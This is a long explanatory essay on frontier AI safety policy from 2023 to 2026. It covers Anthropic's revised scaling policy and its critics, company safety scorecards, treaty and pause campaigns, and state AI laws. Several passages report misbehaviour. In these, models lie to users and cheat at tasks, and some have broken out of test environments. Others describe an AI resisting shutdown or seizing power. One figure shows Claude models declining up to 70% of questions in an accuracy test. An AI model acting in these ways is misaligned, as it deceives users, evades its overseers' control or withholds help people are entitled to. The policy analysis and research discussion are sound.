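Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures include security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its ASL-3 protections.

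Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model whose risks it cannot contain, and a careless competitor is one month behind. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop, unless the situation counted as an extreme emergency. Under the 2024 policy, it could have relaxed its safeguards, but only if it publicly admitted the danger. Version 3.0 contains no promise to wait here, because a month is not a clear lead and the competitor is careless. Anthropic would have to explain in a published risk report why it thought the benefits justified going ahead. If its argument relied heavily on the risks that rivals' models already posed, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve the report.

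The addition in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves this largely unchanged. The company first said in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued that a careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

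Anthropic also found that its thresholds were hard to apply. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. The company had expected that crossing a threshold would produce evidence to persuade governments and competitors, but sceptics could easily dismiss the evidence it had.

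Some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that nobody can yet reliably protect model weights from the most capable state hackers, and that doing so will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

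Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also justified the revision by pointing to incentives. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold means stopping work for months or years, the people who interpret the tests have a strong reason to conclude that it has not. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wanted public goals that were difficult but achievable. The new policy therefore lists such goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as binding.

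### The critics' reply

Most of the critics did not want Anthropic to stop just because it had once said it would. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep the promise. But he thought it had broken a promise that people had relied on, and that this would make later agreements harder among labs and between labs and governments. The old exception covered cases where Anthropic would add little to the danger because a rival had already crossed a threshold. He thought the change went well beyond that, since Anthropic might now be the first to cross one.

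Anthropic's defenders could point out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Critics responded by citing earlier statements from its staff. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such objections "exceedingly lazy takes". Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, and had not claimed that they would never change.

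Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed that Anthropic was right to drop it, but he wanted the company held accountable for making the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed the promise.

Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, initially disliked Anthropic's policy revision but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause alone, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would have abandoned when it mattered. They valued the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But Anthropic still decides what to redact in most cases, and the policy requires outside review of a report only under narrow conditions. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.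 They argued that if Anthropic really believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should campaign harder for regulation.

The critics have the stronger argument about trust. Even when a company has good reasons to drop a promise, doing so can make its next one less believable. But the defenders are right that keeping the old wording would not have preserved much trust for long if Anthropic did not intend to act on it.

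### How well companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues measured compliance with the White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for answers in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

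A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so it may reflect secrecy more than neglect. Companies had not promised to publish details of their security, and some details would help thieves. Some signatories also had few models of their own to protect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, but this does not show that membership helped, because they were also among the companies with the most at stake in AI and the most staff to write reports. Wang and colleagues could not tell how many of the practices companies would have adopted anyway.

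Some safety reports came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety information about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. By its own account, Anthropic's lapses were smaller. In 2024 it found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline and had left some basic techniques out of others. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing (Anthropic 2026).

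The Future of Life Institute's index covers a wider range of conduct. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. It also surveyed the nine companies, and five responded. Seven experts then graded the companies against fixed standards, each in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

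| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The reviewers complained that companies rarely put numbers on their danger thresholds, so outsiders could not tell what would trigger stronger safeguards. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Mistral and Z.ai had still not published the frameworks they promised in Seoul more than two years earlier, though Z.ai helped write one for open-weight models that November.

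The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 pause letter and its panel includes Stuart Russell, who advised on that letter, and the president of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 1047. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The individual grades therefore partly measure agreement with the institute's goals. The institute also relies mostly on public information, so a secretive company and a careless one can get the same grade. Its finding that four leading labs weakened their pause commitments is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

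Future of Life Institute reviewers said Anthropic's decision to drop its best-known promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They still gave its framework the highest grade of the nine, and its overall grade stayed at C+. Anthropic kept its place at the top of the ranking, apparently because its rivals had promised less.

### Signs of cooperation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, despite being each other's closest competitors. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful. Because the models were already public, the tests could not have delayed their release, whereas evaluators working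 inside the labs might be able to delay one.

Anthropic has also kept some of its limits. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. More broadly, however, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military use.

OpenAI tightened some of its rules in November 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The reviews address a criticism the index made in July, that OpenAI had completed outside tests only after many employees were already using a model. The reviews' value depends on who can overrule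 them. Under the 2025 framework, safety staff made recommendations that OpenAI leaders could approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee.

### Competition and disagreement

Competition explains more of the weakening of these commitments than disagreement about the danger does. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote exceptions based on what rivals might do, and neither withdrew its view that AI could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic's record supports this, because it applied its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, when its policy already allowed it to relax them if a competitor was less careful, and later described the burden as reasonable. By 2026, its beliefs about the risk had changed much less than the burden of acting on them, and the measures it declined to promise alone were those that might have stopped its work for years.

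Disagreement still mattered because it determined how competitors would behave. One of Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can contain the risk. If even one of these developers considered the danger exaggerated and so saw no need to produce such evidence, Anthropic would be released from that promise, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

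Anthropic's case also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which many in the safety community reject. If that assumption is wrong, a rival's progress gives the company only a commercial reason to continue, not a safety reason. Habryka, for one, thinks Anthropic should stop building stronger models and campaign for a pause, regardless of its policy.

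## Ban, pause or work inside the labs, 2023 to 2026

Oliver Habryka believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could kill everyone. Some people who share this fear choose to work at Anthropic, while others campaign for laws that require much less than they think the danger calls for. They differ over what governments might agree to and how much a worried employee can change.

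### The case for a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity. Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* why alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, looks so hard. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals by hand but train it by adjusting billions of weights that nobody understands well. Developers still cannot reliably stop their models from lying to users or cheating at tasks. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might kill people to stop them building a rival system, or as a side effect of something else it was doing, and humanity would not get a chance to correct the mistake.

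Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction, rather than the book's near certainty, would be enough to justify a treaty, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far less likely and less deadly accidents. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

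Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 1047's computing threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and the larger gpt-oss model about 5 × 10^24, so people could keep using those models but nobody could train another on that scale.

Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds, so a few companies control the supply. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility. The United States and China would run the treaty by unanimous consent and press other countries to join. As a last resort, members could attack a facility that was developing superintelligence.

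The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise defeat the limits on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take under 10^22 in a little over four years, too few to require monitoring. They regret this restriction but see no other way to keep ordinary computers from eventually becoming dangerous.

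They want every country to take part because they estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also reject waiting for clearer signs of danger, because once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one.

Critics worry that so much surveillance would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might be tempted to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence first.

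The most common objection is that no government would sign. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist yet. MIRI replies that governments often refuse a policy until a crisis or public pressure changes their minds, and suggests starting with smaller steps such as advance notice of large training runs. The campaign group PauseAI tries to build public pressure through lobbying and legal protests. Felix de Simone, an organiser at its American branch, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate campaigning had taught him "we shouldn't trust industry".

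### The case for working inside

The argument for joining a lab can hold even if the lab is irresponsible. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company that pays lip service to AI risk but employs ten people who take it seriously. He thinks such a company may well end up in the lead or among several at the front, and that the ten could substantially reduce the danger. Shlegeris, who talked Connor Leahy out of publishing his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, now works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it has the wrong goals.

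Safety researchers inside an AI company would have little influence and perhaps 3% of its computing power. Their safety measures would have to use few resources and cause colleagues little inconvenience, or the company would drop the measures. The researchers could still gather evidence of danger or make it harder for a model to escape. Researchers elsewhere could help by developing methods simple enough for such a team to use.

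A reader with experience at Google replied that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone else's work, and that the team's share of computing would probably be closer to 0.3%. He thought the team could still do some useful work with that share, such as checking records of how the company used its own models. Other readers warned that a company might block research that made it look bad, or stop hiring people who worried about such risks.

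Access to private information is a weaker reason to join a frontier lab. In *How useful is the information you get*, Shlegeris guesses that the information gained by working at one is worth about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future.

Some insiders want AI systems to do the research needed to align their successors, which would make a long halt unnecessary. Anthropic has a team for this purpose, and OpenAI set one up but later disbanded it. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and that systems that could solve it would be more dangerous to build. They admit that the plan might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

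Shlegeris also thinks that working for modest changes helps people reason well. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he complains that people who campaign for radical change often become sloppy and repeat slogans. But he considers radical activism promising, and says this advantage is not a strong reason to think moderates are right. Moderates inside a lab face a different pressure on their judgment, because their salaries and influence depend on the company.

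### The case for laws that can pass

After Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, Leahy and Gabe, a co-author who gave only his first name, accused much of the safety community of lying. They said many people privately wanted AI development to stop but publicly supported milder measures to seem reasonable. As a result, Leahy and Gabe often heard that most of the community did not want to stop. They considered it lying to hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads people, even if every statement is true.

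Readers defended the moderates, arguing that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 if that has a better chance, provided they do not deny wanting $20. An animal advocate doubted that any social movement would have succeeded without compromise. Another reader suspected that many of the accused did not believe development should stop, and feared that campaigners would treat sincere disagreement as dishonesty.

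The moderates are right that campaigning for a second choice is honest. But as Leahy and Gabe pointed out, a legislator who hears only the second choice may think it is all the experts want. Stating both preferences would avoid this but would somewhat reduce the moderates' influence. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes close to stating both. It accepts that weaker laws could be stepping stones, while presenting the treaty as a measure that would address the main problem.

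Modest measures have sometimes been hard to pass or keep. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which its supporters called "the bare minimum", and President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order. Transformer reported that the European Union was set to weaken and delay its AI Act. These setbacks weaken the argument that asking for less is the realistic choice, though they don't make a treaty more likely.

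### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that companies would do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported its development.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 |
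|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Make extinction risk a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence |
| Duration | At least six months | No halt | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

The Superintelligence Statement asked for a longer halt than the pause letter but did not cover existing kinds of AI. It set no limit on computing power and named no body to decide when scientists had reached a consensus. A lab could therefore keep training stronger models and say none was superintelligent yet. MIRI's treaty would close that gap, but fewer people would sign a document that also restricted research and authorised military strikes.

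The vague wording helped the institute attract an unusually wide range of supporters. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 at the launch, including Prince Harry. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures, including some from researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which were trying to build the technology the researchers wanted prohibited.

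### Anthropic and the people who left

Anthropic's supporters say it raises the standard for everyone, and other companies did copy its safety framework. Transformer also credits safety researchers inside the labs with winning substantial computing power for alignment research. Critics say Anthropic adds another strong competitor to the race and makes racing look respectable. Leahy and Gabe complained that scaling policies like Anthropic's let people claim there was an acceptable way to keep going.

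Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, so neither side can prove its case. But any lab can use the usual defence, that somebody less careful would otherwise take the lead, and if each company believes it is the responsible one, all of them have a reason to hurry. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has given a similar reason for taking part, that the race would happen without him.

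Some researchers have left the labs and criticised them publicly. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so he objected to OpenAI's conduct but not to working at a frontier lab. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that the "world is in peril". He blamed several connected crises and was proud of his work at the company, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. That month another safety researcher, Dylan Scandinaro, left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, VKTR reported.

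Resignations are a poor measure of protest. Shlegeris had talked to many people who left leading labs because they thought their employer was too careless. Most had not criticised the company directly, and the main reason they gave for leaving was that the work was unpleasant and their research would go better elsewhere. One reader replied that about six people had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Another, a former employee, said distrust of its leaders had been a significant reason for leaving, but its safety policies had not.

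Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026 drew far more attention. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

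Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that competition would force it to. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but little evidence about whether Anthropic was already cutting corners.

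Two senior Anthropic researchers backed parts of his account while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anthropic's supporters can point out that its staff felt free to say this, though critics can reply that the company still kept building AI.

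### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind different estimates of existential risk from AI. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. About 16% of respondents worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with several technical ideas.

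Respondents tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that might resist control. Those who saw it as a tool also tended to expect that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch off one that misbehaved. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought those risks were overstated.

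Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gain power. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

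However, ignorance probably explains only a little of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry may also lead people to read more about safety. Field assigned respondents one of four short readings, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction, and found no clear change in their views.

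The survey is better at explaining why some experts dismiss the danger than why those who accept it disagree about strategy. It included at most about ten safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship programme. Most of them wanted to build human-level AI "eventually, but not soon", an answer that both a treaty campaigner and an Anthropic employee could give.

### Whether radicals help moderates

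A movement's most radical members may make its moderates look reasonable by comparison, or discredit them by association. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in experiments with about 2,800 people, using animal rights and climate campaigns, and reported in 2022 that a radical group increased support for a moderate one. The increase came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from radical demands. The finding therefore has limited relevance to AI, because MIRI and PauseAI combine a radical demand with conventional tactics.

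Other studies examine how radicals affect the cause as a whole. Anthropocene Magazine (2025) describes an experiment in which extreme climate protests reduced support for the protesters but increased people's concern about climate change and their intention to act on it. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports that reading a single news article had weak effects on British opinion. The researchers asked twelve colleagues which of the mixed results mattered more. Six leaned towards the effect on support for policies, one chose the effect on whether people identified as environmentalists, and five were unsure.

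No published experiment appears to have tested whether radical AI campaigners help or hurt moderate ones. The closest is a study of AI and jobs, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and gave them petitions to sign. It concluded that politicising AI made people harder to mobilise. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups of American conservatives and liberals responded well to a case for safety rules that began with jobs and harm to children, then turned to models escaping from tests, and mentioned catastrophe last. Neither study compared a radical group with a moderate one.

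The history of the AI campaigns gives some support to both views. Leahy and Gabe complained that Amodei used the demand for a moratorium as an example of extremism, and that supporters of scaling policies called their own approach a "pragmatic middle ground". A radical flank is supposed to help moderates in this way, by making their policy look sensible, but the radicals resented it because they lost credibility in the process.

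People can now say more in public than they could in 2023. Leahy and Gabe had wanted safety staff at the labs to say openly that there was more than a 10% chance everyone would die, and in 2026 Hubinger said almost exactly that. But it is hard to credit the radicals with this change. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Coxon's post got more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Leike two years earlier. By the time Coxon posted, models had broken out of test environments, and most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes. Lichtenberg also warns that a claim can spread through repetition, whether or not the evidence for it has improved.

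The damage from criticism between allies is also hard to trace. The criticism has continued, and Soares criticised even the July 2026 letter in which lab employees asked for tools to slow AI development. But politer radicals would not have removed the risk that a lab pausing alone in 2023 would lose ground to its rivals. Nor would they have answered Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, which was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a false sense of security.

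## State laws, federal pre-emption and campaign money, 2025 to 2026

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California and New York passed narrower laws that require large AI companies to disclose how they manage dangerous models. Most frontier labs were willing to accept disclosure, but they disagreed over whether outsiders should also test the models and whether Congress should override the states.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

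SB 53, Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, disclose risks and protect whistleblowers (Ticong, 2025, *Anthropic Backs SB 53*). Newsom signed it in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

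SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The state can fine a developer for making false statements about that risk. But SB 53 lacks SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it does not require a shutdown capability or an outside audit. A company could therefore comply by writing a fairly weak plan and following it.

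New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, co-written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. The version it passed barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to drop the bar on release, cut the fines and follow California's approach. Hayden Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, reported that a group of technology companies and universities had spent roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the bill, and that the advertisements may have reached more than two million people.

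| Law | Outside checks | Deadline for reporting incidents | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Yearly audit | 72 hours | 30% of the cost of training computation | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
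| SB 315, Illinois | Yearly audit | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risks | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version of the New York law. Dario Amodei later denied that Anthropic had settled for a weak bill in California. In a December 2026 post, he wrote that Anthropic had drafted something stronger, but that SB 53's sponsors needed at least one other large AI company to be neutral. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026) ("Training Claude while braking AI") printed the post in full in Chinese.

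The Illinois law requires the yearly audit that California had given up. According to Terms.Law (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, and state laws had moved from requiring self-reporting to requiring outside audits in about ten months. This fits Amodei's view that SB 53 was a first step. But OpenAI had also backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would limit developers' liability for catastrophes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators draft liability bills, told Fortune (2026) that developers would get "near total protection" in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

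### The European code

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to document their general-purpose models and to assess and reduce the most serious risks of the most powerful ones. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that gives companies one way to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

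Developers who follow the safety chapter write a framework, test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and report to the EU's AI Office. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless they can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or that they could not find anyone qualified. California's law requires developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any.

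OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Mistral and Meta both publish many of their model weights, so the companies did not split according to whether their models were open or closed.

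As part of its campaign over SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies that had signed the EU code, or agreed to federal safety testing, as already complying with California's requirements. This would have spared such companies duplicate paperwork, but California's enforcement would have depended on EU or federal decisions.

### Massachusetts and outside tests

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed different versions of proposed Massachusetts rules for frontier AI, which legislators were considering as part of a large economic development bill. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and public reports on the results. It also allowed the attorney general to sue companies that broke the rules and seek civil penalties. A few weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions, according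 to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

The interval between tests matters because labs release models often. A lab that released a stronger model every two months would release about six between yearly audits and three between six-monthly tests. If testers found a serious fault at the end of a six-month period, the first of the three models might already have been in use for most of that time. More frequent tests shorten the delay but don't remove it, because none of these schedules necessarily requires a test before each release.

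The Massachusetts House dropped the language that Anthropic had praised as "the strongest AI safeguards in the country", MASSterList reported. By 23 July the Senate was working on its own frontier AI chapter, and its *Senate No. 3224* (2026) contains an amendment defining the employees responsible for managing critical safety incidents. Anthropic paid for a survey of 1,264 registered voters, which MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) summarised as broad support for the rules. A sponsor chooses what to ask and when to publish, so the poll is better evidence of Anthropic's commitment to the campaign than of how voters would weigh the drawbacks.

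By September the proposal required evaluations every four months. Anthropic and safety groups supported it and OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI had written to legislators on 18 and 19 August that Massachusetts should copy Illinois instead, as Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) recounts. OpenAI was therefore willing to accept yearly audits, but it objected to evaluations of the models themselves every four months. A committee of both chambers had to decide whether to keep the language.

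CCIA and SIIA (2026), two trade associations whose members include some of the largest technology companies, made a different objection. They argued that nobody had yet established the standards or trained the evaluators for mandatory audits, and wanted Massachusetts to study first whether a workable system existed, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. Anthropic's biology tests give this argument some support, since their results were ambiguous even after a long laboratory trial. But companies have little reason to pay for a profession of independent evaluators until somebody requires evaluations.

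### The attempts to override the states

Congress could pre-empt all these laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate made the moratorium a condition of federal funding, and some Republicans tried to negotiate a five-year version, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

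Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium on all state AI laws, but so had many Republican governors and child-safety groups. It threatened rules unrelated to catastrophic risk, so it was easy to unite people who would not have agreed about SB 1047. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned later that year that pre-emption would be "a massive blow" to laws protecting children online, workers and privacy (S&P Global, 2025).

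President Trump then tried to override state AI laws by executive order. Duball, in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, described a draft that leaked in November, and Trump signed the final version in December. The order told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought the administration's legal theories might face significant obstacles in court, because the president was trying to displace state laws without a new act of Congress.

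The order had uneven results. Only the Justice Department met the March deadline for carrying out its part, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026). The order named just one state law, Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems, but Axios expected the frontier laws in California and New York to be early targets as well. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that Colorado agreed to pause enforcement the same day the Justice Department joined a case against its law. A court blocked enforcement three days later, and legislators then advanced a narrower replacement.

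Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the Federal Communications Commission's parallel attempt to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a more serious compromise, a draft that combined federal safety rules for frontier models with a three-year override of state AI laws. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state legislators feared Congress would again take away their powers. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its override was so broad that the draft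 would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version called the FRONTIER Act in July.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic told Congress in June not to block state AI rules without first passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill, and many safety advocates concluded that the company was not keeping to that condition.

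Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden state frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and required independent evaluations in their place. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that only the Commerce Department could have suspended a model, and that it would have had to ask a federal court for an order. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

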